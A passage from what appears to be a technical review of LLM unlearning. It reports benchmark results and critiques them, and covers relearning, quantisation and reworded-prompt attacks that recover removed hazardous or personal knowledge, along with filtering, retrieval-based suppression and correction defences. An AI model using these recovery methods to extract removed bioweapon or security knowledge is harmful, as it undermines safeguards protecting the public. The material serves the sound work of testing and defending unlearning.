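| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not tested |
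| No unlearning | | | | 87.5 |

By this measure, unlearning hardly helped. SimNPO had a nearly perfect benchmark score and still leaked three quarters of the time.

Some of the leaks are beyond doubt. One model repeated, word for word, a sentence about how an author's artistic father and sociologist mother had shaped his style, which is too specific to guess. The paper's main example is less convincing. When asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the model answered Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from his name.

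The judge also counted some wrong answers as leaks. Al-Kuwaiti's parents were a florist and a game developer. One model's answer was an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored it 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge about three. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

It is also unclear how much the rewording contributed. The plainest style, which was little more than a direct request for the facts, produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so the models would probably have "leaked" on the original questions too. Either the judge was too lenient, or the forget quality metric, which compares probabilities rather than written answers, did not detect that the models were still answering. Both are plausible, especially since the statistical test used only 40 questions.

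When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These low rates are weaker evidence of forgetting than they appear. The researchers scored the translated replies by counting words shared with the reference answer instead of using the judge, and the rates were almost identical for all four methods, which suggests that the measure depended more on the language than on what each model had retained. They also did not run the translated questions on the model before unlearning, which might have scored just as low.

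Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of shared words. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method kept accuracy on WMDP's biology questions between 24.4% and 24.7% in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Rewording the prompts raised accuracy to 26.6% at most. The method therefore holds up well when the questions change, but these results don't show whether accuracy would stay low after further training.

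Repeating a question can also recover an answer. Many evaluations make the model choose the most probable next word every time, whereas deployed chatbots usually pick among the probable words at random. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing would never come up in such an evaluation, but it has an 87% chance of coming up at least once in 100 random tries. *Leak@k* (2025) tested unlearned models this way on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP and found that supposedly forgotten information came back on all three.

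### Looking for answers inside the model

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines published models whose developers had used unlearning to remove knowledge of computer security. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures.

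Some of the 23 models scored about 25% when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the four written answers. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

The methods hid answers in two main ways. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seemed to block the answer near the model's output, after earlier layers had computed it. With other methods, any text about security disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that did best on the ordinary test worked this second way.

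For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers found that unlearning had shifted the activations on security questions in one common direction. Cancelling that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is strong evidence that the weights still held the knowledge, because a single direction, the same for every question, cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different questions.

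### Relearning and compression

Recovery tests that change the weights go back to at least 2024, when Łucki and colleagues showed that supposedly removed abilities could return after fine-tuning or under carefully adapted prompts. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) recount this finding in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovering knowledge still in a model's weights from learning it anew. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning could not have taught the model those facts, they must have remained in its weights.

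Further training can restore removed knowledge even if the new training data doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning with a small amount of loosely related text. But the data does seem to need some connection to the subject. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant examples restored the knowledge completely, while irrelevant ones did not. Some of its recovery tests aimed at biology also brought back knowledge of computer security. So if the company fine-tunes the assistant on next year's safety reports, it might accidentally restore the injured employee's name.

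Compression can undo unlearning without any training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, operators often quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, and the nearest values available are 0.4 and 0.5. Both weights round to 0.4, so quantisation erases the change. Unlearning methods that prioritise preserving other abilities are particularly vulnerable because they tend to make small changes.

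Researchers first reported in 2024 that 4-bit quantisation brought back a substantial part of the forgotten material in a Llama 2 model tested on the MUSE benchmark. The LessWrong post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B on another benchmark, TOFU. An operator should therefore test the compressed version it plans to release as well as the original.

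### Defences against relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few dominant directions. Relearning then restores those directions first, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

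recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is how much the activations vary along direction k, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The researchers' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions when calculating the forget term.

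Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with CIR, an earlier defence that Sondej and Yang (2025) introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. CIR removes features that many texts share before it calculates each weight update, so that the update affects only what is specific to the unwanted facts. Xiao and colleagues followed Deeb and Roger's design by unlearning all the facts, fine-tuning the model on 80% of them and testing it on the other 20%. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's security questions. MLP Breaking pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction, much as circuit breaking does.

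| Method | MMLU | Hazardous questions after unlearning | Hazardous questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

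Without a defence, relearning restored nearly all the removed knowledge. The best combination kept accuracy within seven points of guessing and hardly affected general knowledge, which is progress. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, since MCU alone lowered the relearned score by less than four points. But CIR was much less useful with RMU, including on the biology questions, where it lowered the relearned score only from 49.8% to 47.6%.

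These results come from one model and one kind of relearning. Someone with more text, more time or a different training procedure might recover more of the knowledge, and the formula above implies that enough steps would reverse any change. Xiao and colleagues argue that this won't happen along the minor directions, because the updates from different examples cancel out there. Their claim needs testing against people who know about the defence and try to get round it. Models that never trained on the hazardous text also resist relearning.

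### Damage to related knowledge

A model that has forgotten how to build a biological weapon should still be able to explain how a hospital identifies an infection. MMLU is a poor check of this because very few of its questions concern microbiology or computer security. Diamant and colleagues used a language model to write 100 harmless questions close to each hazardous subject and added them to WMDP. They also ran a series of recovery tests and kept the highest score. The table gives their biology results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages. ELM and OrthoGrad are two other approximate methods.

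| Method | Hazardous, asked directly | Hazardous, strongest recovery test | MMLU | Harmless but closely related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO appear equally effective when the model is questioned directly. Attempts to extract the removed knowledge recovered most of it from the SimNPO model but almost none from the RMU model. However, the RMU model also did no better than guessing on the harmless questions. It seems to have lost most of its knowledge of biology, which would explain why so little of the dangerous part could be extracted.

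On Zephyr 7B, the other model tested, the broad scores showed almost none of the damage. RMU lowered the MMLU score by one point and the score on school and college biology by three, but accuracy on the closely related questions fell from 98% to 47%.

The new questions have their own weaknesses. A model with 8 billion weights answered all 100 correctly before unlearning, so they were probably easier than the "expert-level" label suggests. A human expert checked the security questions but not the biology ones. Neither weakness could explain losses of 50 to 70 points.

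Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used software to search for knowledge that models had lost through unlearning. In the worst case, the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of test questions that it could answer before unlearning. The software looked for questions likely to fail, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

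The damage can also reach subjects with no apparent connection to the request. A model represents different people, brands and groups partly along shared directions, so removing one may damage the representation of another. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that somebody could exploit this by requesting legitimate removals that damage an unrelated target. The model would still pass a test limited to the named material, so the operator also needs to test a protected list of subjects that nobody asked it to remove.

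### When the test supplies the answer

A recovery test can produce the right answer even if the model has forgotten it. The prompt may contain a clue, the training data may include the answer, or the model may guess correctly. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), whose procedure Gupta and colleagues adapted, is open to this objection. Rybak and colleagues used one model to write thousands of rewordings of each question and improve the most successful ones. On 400 TOFU questions, models treated with seven unlearning methods leaked between 0% and 4.75% of the answers when given the original wording, and between 8.25% and 60% after the search for rewordings. On 100 of WMDP's biology questions, the highest rate was 93%.

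However, the model writing the prompts had access to the correct answers, so it may have included hints. On a multiple-choice test, it only needed to steer the other model towards one letter. The TOFU figures are more credible than the WMDP ones, because invented biographical details are harder to guess by chance than one of four letters. Diamant and colleagues had the same problem with an automatic method called PAIR, which they dropped because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

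Fine-tuning can leak answers too. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes a recovery procedure in which a model generates its own training examples. It worked very well on personal details from the emails of the energy company Enron. An audit then found 25 to 27 of the exact target answers among the examples selected for training. Because the model had produced them, they may still show that it held the information, but the fine-tuning was partly just repeating the answers. The audit could rule out this repetition only in a separate control with identities the procedure had not seen.

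Deeb and Roger's design avoids this objection for relearning, because the tested facts are not in the training data and can't be inferred from it. The design requires facts that are independent of each other, which are easier to choose for dates of events than for connected knowledge like virology.

The most general control is to run the same recovery test on a model that never learned the material. Let L_u be the leak rate after unlearning, L_b the rate before it and L_0 the rate for the model that never learned the material. A rough estimate of how much of the leakage survived is:

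(L_u − L_0) / (L_b − L_0)

Gupta and colleagues do not report L_0, the leak rate their lenient judge would have given a model never trained on the authors. If L_0 were 10%, 81% of the leakage would have remained after NPO; if it were 60%, only 47% would have. Their main conclusion would hold in both cases, but the second would be a considerably better result for unlearning.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses this control on TOFU to check a test that tries to detect unlearning from a model's replies alone. The scores for retrained models were consistent with 0.5, or chance, at all three sizes tested. Models taught to answer "I don't know" were easier to detect. Counting words such as "not" and "can't" gave a score of 0.61 for a model with 1 billion weights and 0.88 for one with 8 billion. Refusals can therefore reveal that an operator has removed something.

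The company's ideal control would be an assistant fine-tuned again without the accident report. If the company can afford that, it should deploy that assistant, since repeating the fine-tuning without the report is exact unlearning. Otherwise, it can ask the same reworded questions about an invented accident. If the judge finds leaks there, it is counting guesses as leaks, since there was no real accident to learn about.

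## When one layer supplies what the other has lost

Removing information from one layer can fail because the other still supplies it. The company could fine-tune its assistant again without the accident report, but the assistant would still name the injured employee if it could search a folder containing a copy. Removing the report from the index can likewise fail if the assistant still uses the old weights. Some researchers propose using the index to stop a model from revealing information stored in its weights.

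### Reintroducing a removed concept

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no unlearning method can stop a model from using knowledge that somebody puts back into its context. Their example is a developer who wants a model that cannot reason about tigers. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model builds complex concepts out of simpler ones. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped. A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.
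2. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, leaving a model equivalent to one that never came across tigers in training.
3. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped". The developer can't remove those as well without damaging what the model can do with cats and zebras.
4. Language models can pick up a new concept from a description in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability is known as in-context learning.
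5. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat therefore has a model that can reason about tigers again.

If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and x a question about tigers, the claim is:

M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

A better unlearning method would not help, because the removal was already perfect. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that filters have limits, partly because a harmless question can become harmful when combined with others. Refusals can also leak information, since refusing to give a particular chemical recipe shows a malicious user which recipe to look for.

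The paper argues without experiments and leaves open how much the model contributes. Someone who can define a tiger already knows what a tiger is. But in the paper's more serious example, a user describes a bomb by its properties without using the word, and the model works out a recipe from the chemistry it still knows. The danger therefore depends on how much related knowledge remains in the model. Shumailov and colleagues limit the argument to forbidden subjects and exclude privacy, which seems right. A model can't work out an injured employee's name from general knowledge, so the name would have to come from a user who already knew it.

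An index makes the problem worse because the user no longer has to supply the missing piece. The search software fetches it, and the user only needs to know what to ask for.

### Models that never learned the material

The strongest test of this argument would use models that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built such models with their two-stage screen for training data, described earlier. They targeted biology related to biological weapons, using research papers that are not very dangerous themselves as a proxy.

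For the keyword stage, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to the subject. In tests, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Target documents made up about a third of the test set. They are much rarer in ordinary training data, so a larger share of the documents flagged there would be harmless.

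The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received unfiltered data. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter did the same in that stage but added the classifier in the final stage. Even running both the keyword list and the classifier on all the data would have added less than 1% to the training computation.

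A model can score well above chance on the WMDP biology questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the questions, about a third, when shown only the answer choices. The table therefore separates those questions from the rest.

| Training data | All questions (%) | Guessable questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
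|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models still did better than guessing when they could see the four options. When the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer separately, the filtered models did only about as well as guessing. This suggests they had learned to take multiple-choice tests rather than learned the biology. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

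Filtering also held up well against relearning. The researchers trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after training, such as circuit breaking. However, O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that this training can improve a filtered model's score, though it stays well below that of the unfiltered model.

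Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking in an unfiltered model. This matters in practice because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone able to run 100 could run more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But much of that text was published research, so a determined group may be able to assemble something similar for less.

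The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. This may be because even wrong biology papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

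Filtering seems to suit some kinds of material better than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

### Giving the models the source text

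The researchers next tested what happens when a search supplies the missing knowledge. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the target collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, but hard for a non-expert unless the abstract was provided, which would make them trivial. They tested each model twice, once with only the questions (closed-book) and once with the relevant abstract in its context (open-book).

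The filtered models performed well on the open-book test. They could use the material even though they had never learned it, as expected from Shumailov and colleagues' argument.

Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when an abstract in their context contained the answer. Filtering keeps the facts out of the weights, while circuit breaking disrupts the processing of text about them, wherever it comes from. This disruption would presumably also affect a scientist who wanted a summary of a harmless virology paper.

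The researchers then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning each model on the target papers and giving it the abstract. This worked on every model, including those with both defences. It probably worked because fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplied the information the filter had removed.

The open-book test is easier than real misuse. Its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so it mostly measures reading comprehension. Planning an experiment from several technical papers takes background knowledge that a filtered model may lack, and the test did not measure that kind of planning. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with a search tool could find the paper without the model, so the model may give little extra help in such cases. This argument is more convincing for a short abstract than for a long paper the user can't understand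 alone.

These were also small models for 2025, without the usual training to follow instructions, and larger ones are probably better at using unfamiliar text. Still, it is fairly clear that keeping knowledge out of the weights protects only to the extent that the operator controls what enters the model's context. A company that runs its own assistant can screen the index, and might reserve some documents for trusted users. A developer that publishes its weights has no such control, because anyone who downloads them can connect the model to any collection of papers.

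### When the weights still answer

The reverse problem arises when an operator cleans the index but leaves the weights alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Agentic Unlearning*, using a medical assistant with a long-term memory. They use the term "backflow" when the two layers contaminate each other again after a removal. For example, the company might delete the accident report from the assistant's memory. The assistant could then name the injured employee from its weights, and the memory software could save that conversation, putting her name back in the memory. The name could also return to the weights if the company later trained the assistant on its saved conversations.

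The method cleans the memory first, so that the deleted material isn't in the context while the weights are changing. It immediately blocks the target entries, then follows a graph that records which items were derived from which others. It deletes items that depended only on the targets and keeps shared ones that still have another source. Next, it trains the model to respond to the forgotten questions with the same predictions as an untrained model with random weights, while continuing ordinary training on a retain set. This is meant to make the model uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

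In a demonstration, the assistant stored medical questions and answers, used them, and then received a request to delete some of them. Searches for the deleted entries always succeeded before the request and never afterwards, which fully meets the usual standard for deletion from an index.

A separate test measured whether the assistant could still answer 100 medical exam questions that the researchers had chosen for it to forget. They used a model with 8 billion weights that already had medical training. The membership test in the table measures how well someone could tell from the model's behaviour which questions it had trained on, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

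| What the researchers changed | Forgotten questions (%) | New questions (%) | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Memory and weights | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

Cleaning the memory alone lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by less than 4 percentage points. After both removals, the assistant still answered 73% correctly.

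The results on new questions suggest that this figure is not a failure. The original assistant correctly answered 91% of exam questions it had never seen, slightly more than the 89.3% it scored on the ones it was supposed to forget. Its general medical knowledge was evidently enough to answer questions it didn't remember. An assistant that had never seen the 100 questions would therefore probably score around 90% on them. A score of 73% is too low to match that assistant, and the gap could reveal which questions had been removed. The membership scores are better evidence, and they favour cleaning both layers.

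On a second benchmark, rebuilding the memory without the forgotten entries cut accuracy on them to 72%, although the weights had not changed. This is hard to explain, because another of the paper's tables shows the same model scoring 84.7% on that benchmark with no memory. The main tables don't measure how often backflow occurs, so it remains a plausible risk with little direct evidence about its size.

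### Unlearning in a complete assistant

Medical exams are a poor subject for this kind of test because a good model can work out the answers, a problem that invented facts avoid. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a memory and a tool for searching a fixed set of local web pages to the TOFU benchmark, which covers 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods to remove ten of these authors from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then tested each model alone, with memory, with search and with both.

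The table gives the results for Qwen. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words a reply shares with the correct answer. KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about the other authors.

| Method | Authors | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgotten | 43.6 | | | |
| | Others | 43.4 | | | |
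| Gradient ascent with a retain term | Forgotten | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| | Others | 32.0 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | Forgotten | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| | Others | 19.1 | 48.8 | 18.7 | 63.0 |
| NPO | Forgotten | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| | Others | 24.7 | 51.6 | 15.1 | 52.8 |

KL minimisation looks like the best of the three methods when the model is tested alone, at least on the forgotten authors. An operator who tested only the weights would have chosen it, even though it leaked the most in the complete assistant.

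Many of the low scores in the search column reflect a malfunction, because Qwen returned an empty reply to between 24% and 58% of questions when it had the search tool. Scores for the other authors fell just as badly, which would be easy to miss in a test that covered only the forgotten authors.

Adding memory raised the scores for forgotten authors in five of the six combinations of model and method. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights. But according to a caption, neither the memory nor the web pages included the forgotten authors, while elsewhere the paper describes a collection of pages built from all 200 authors. If the caption is right, the memory could not have supplied the missing answers. Either the weights still held the facts and the extra text helped the model produce them, or the model learned from entries about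 other authors which words such answers usually contain. The main results can't separate these explanations because they don't include a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

The operator should test each layer alone and also test the assistant as people will use it, with memory and search connected. If the weights turn out to hold the answer and the operator can't change them, a strict instruction to answer only from retrieved passages may keep that answer out of the reply, as it did in Fasolino's tests. This suppresses the knowledge without removing it, and an index can be used to suppress it more directly.

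### Using the index to hide what the weights hold

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, propose adding entries to an index instead of deleting them. Each entry contains a description of the forbidden subject, so that a search on that subject will find the entry, and an instruction to keep the subject secret. An entry for Harry Potter describes the novels and then prohibits the assistant from generating anything about their characters, plots or magical creatures.

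To write an entry, one language model drafts the order, and the software checks whether the target model refuses a question about the subject. If the target model answers, the software tries another draft. The target model writes the descriptions, by default from five angles, so that the search can easily find the entry however a user phrases the question. When a user asks about Harry Potter, the search places the entry in the context and the model follows the order. Questions on other subjects don't retrieve the entry and get normal answers.

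The researchers tested the method on 100 Wikipedia subjects, with five questions about each. It succeeded on every question with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 2 7B. On the Llama model, three other methods each succeeded at most 39% of the time. Hiding five subjects took 63 seconds, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent, and hardly affected the model's general ability. The method also works on a rented model.

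A perfect score here is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears, because the judge counted refusals as forgetting. The method also fails whenever the search misses the entry. GPT-4o, which the researchers used for the search, found the right entry every time. Two ordinary search models found it about 98% of the time and missed it when the question didn't contain the subject's name. Some prompts designed to override a model's instructions also defeated the method, although its success rate stayed above 87%.

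Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has the knowledge. For personal data, the method makes matters worse. In their example of hiding a training record, the entry gives a woman's full name, street address and email address, followed by a request to keep them secret. An operator using this method on the accident report would have to put the report back into the index. If an engineer later deleted everything about the accident from the index, that would also remove the request for secrecy, and the assistant could start naming the employee again.

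### Correcting an answer before the user sees it

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, check the answer instead of relying on the question. Their system, CURE, keeps a searchable list of facts that must not appear. The model first writes a draft, which the user doesn't see. The software searches the list using both the question and the draft, and passes the closest entries to a corrector, a small set of extra weights attached to the model for this step only. The corrector gives one score for "leak" and another for "no leak". It rewrites the draft if:

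σ(z_leak − z_no leak) > τ

Here z stands for the scores, σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold the operator sets. If the result is below τ, the user gets the draft unchanged.

Searching with the draft helps with indirect questions. One of the invented authors in TOFU is a Taiwanese writer of leadership books whose father is a civil engineer. A user might ask what the father of a Taiwanese leadership author does for a living. The question contains no name, so a filter on questions may miss it, but if the draft contains "civil engineer", the search can match that phrase.

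The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B revealed facts about the forgotten authors. ECO is a filter that detects forbidden questions and corrupts them before they reach the model.

| System | Direct questions (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |
| ECO | 12.75 | 13.85 |
| CURE | 2.25 | 4.80 |
| Model never trained on these authors | 23.75 | 3.60 |

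RMU and ECO did well on direct questions but hardly helped with indirect ones. CURE reduced leakage on both without lowering the scores for other authors, and took only about a third more time per answer. The operator can add new facts to the list without retraining the corrector. CURE's performance stayed steady in a test with 20 successive requests, while NPO ruined the model after a few.

The last row shows how CURE differs from unlearning. A model that had never learned about these authors still revealed 23.75% of the facts by guessing from patterns in the other biographies. CURE also blocks correct guesses, so it reveals fewer of the facts than that model did.

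The same effect is more extreme on multiple-choice questions. On WMDP's biology questions, CURE cut the accuracy of Zephyr 7B from 62.45% to 0.08%, while the model still chose one of the four options 97% of the time. A model that had forgotten the subject would be right about a quarter of the time by guessing. To score almost zero, the system has to identify the right answer and avoid it. In principle, a user could exploit this by offering only two options and picking the one the system didn't choose, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

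CURE's list also contained the exact questions and answers used in the WMDP test, so the result doesn't show that CURE could hide a whole subject. The list puts everything the operator wants to hide in one place, and a thief would find it more useful than the model.

Both systems suppress information that the original weights still contain, using an added component to hold it back. This works only while every question has to pass through that component. As O'Brien and colleagues observe, suppression is only plausible where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without the index or the corrector.

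### Combinations of clean and unclean layers

The table shows what a user could obtain from each combination of layers if no suppression were in place. A layer is clean if it contains neither the target nor material that implies it.

| | Clean index | Unclean index |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean weights** | Lucky guesses, and whatever the model can work out from material the user supplies | Anything the search finds, often word for word, with explanations from the model's general knowledge |
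| **Unclean weights** | Whatever the model recalls, perhaps only after rewording or further training, and usually without a source | The retrieved text, plus details from the weights that the text leaves out, and an answer from the weights when the search fails |

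## Building systems so that facts can be deleted

Most developers train a model on all the text they have collected and deal with removal requests afterwards. A few research groups have instead tried to decide before training what someone may later want to remove, and to store it where they can easily delete it.

### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

During its original training, a limited memory language model learns to fetch facts from a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built the first ones at Cornell University. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact became a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, which gave 54.6 million entries.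 The software also wrote each lookup into the training text, roughly like this:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The training loss skips the value that comes back from the database:

L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t · log P_θ(x_t | all earlier tokens)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for tokens in the returned value and 1 for nearly all others. The model is therefore not trained to predict the date inside the brackets. It is trained to predict the date that follows, but it only has to copy that date from the context. It also learns to write the lookup.

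When someone uses the model, it writes a lookup. The software finds the entry with the most similar embedding and inserts its value, and the model continues writing. Deleting the entry should therefore delete the fact.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, by deleting the entries for 5% of them. The model then passed the benchmark's statistical test without losing general usefulness, and its weights did not change. NPO, the unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less probable, made an ordinary model less useful and made its answers about the other authors worse.

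A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), drops the rigid format of subject and relation. It lets any short piece of text serve as a stored fact and uses the model's internal activations as the search query. Its largest index held 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and general web pages. Deleting entries again passed the same TOFU test without harming the model, while NPO again damaged it.

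TOFU is an easy test for this design. The researchers added the facts about the invented authors to the database themselves, so they knew which entries to delete. A real person's address might appear in hundreds of entries with different wording.

Both groups also switched the database off to see what the weights stored anyway. The table gives percentages for Zhao and colleagues' model with 382 million weights and for Feldman and colleagues' model with 360 million, trained on web text. In T-REx, the model supplies the missing end of a factual sentence. TriviaQA is a quiz, and FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.

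| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Feldman and colleagues, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The weights clearly hold fewer facts than an ordinary model's, but they still hold many. Some of the remaining answers must be guesses, since a sentence that begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" has few likely endings. Others probably come from facts that the marking software missed, which the model trains on as usual. When Feldman and colleagues checked 25 Wikipedia documents, the software had missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, with a collection of 2.2 billion entries, it would leave tens of millions of facts unmarked.

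Models built this way scored about the same as ordinary models on general language tests and were more factually accurate. They take more engineering work, because a developer has to mark the entire training collection and train a new model from scratch. Lookups also make the original version slower to train and run. The successor uses the model's own activations as index keys, and Feldman and colleagues have yet to work out how to adapt the index after fine-tuning. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the database can hold facts such as birth dates but not abilities such as designing a virus.

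### An audit under three conditions

In July 2026, Arya Raeesi and Hanna Roed of the University of California, Berkeley published *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, which tests whether deletion works in Zhao and colleagues' largest model. They asked each question under three conditions:

1. The database is intact and retrieval is on.
2. They have deleted the fact's entry, and retrieval is on.
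3. They have deleted the entry, and retrieval is off.

Two measures follow for each fact f:

L(f) = 1 if the answer is right in condition 3, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if the answer is right in condition 2 but wrong in condition 3, and 0 otherwise

The average of L, called parametric leakage, is how often the model supplies a deleted fact from its weights alone. The average of R is how often the model can supply the fact only with retrieval, even though the entry is gone.

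Besides the model's own database, Raeesi and Roed built twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, in four versions designed to make deletion harder. They deleted each fact under all its known aliases and asked about it in six ways. The resulting 12,228 deletion tests covered only 2,038 targets, many of which recurred in several versions.

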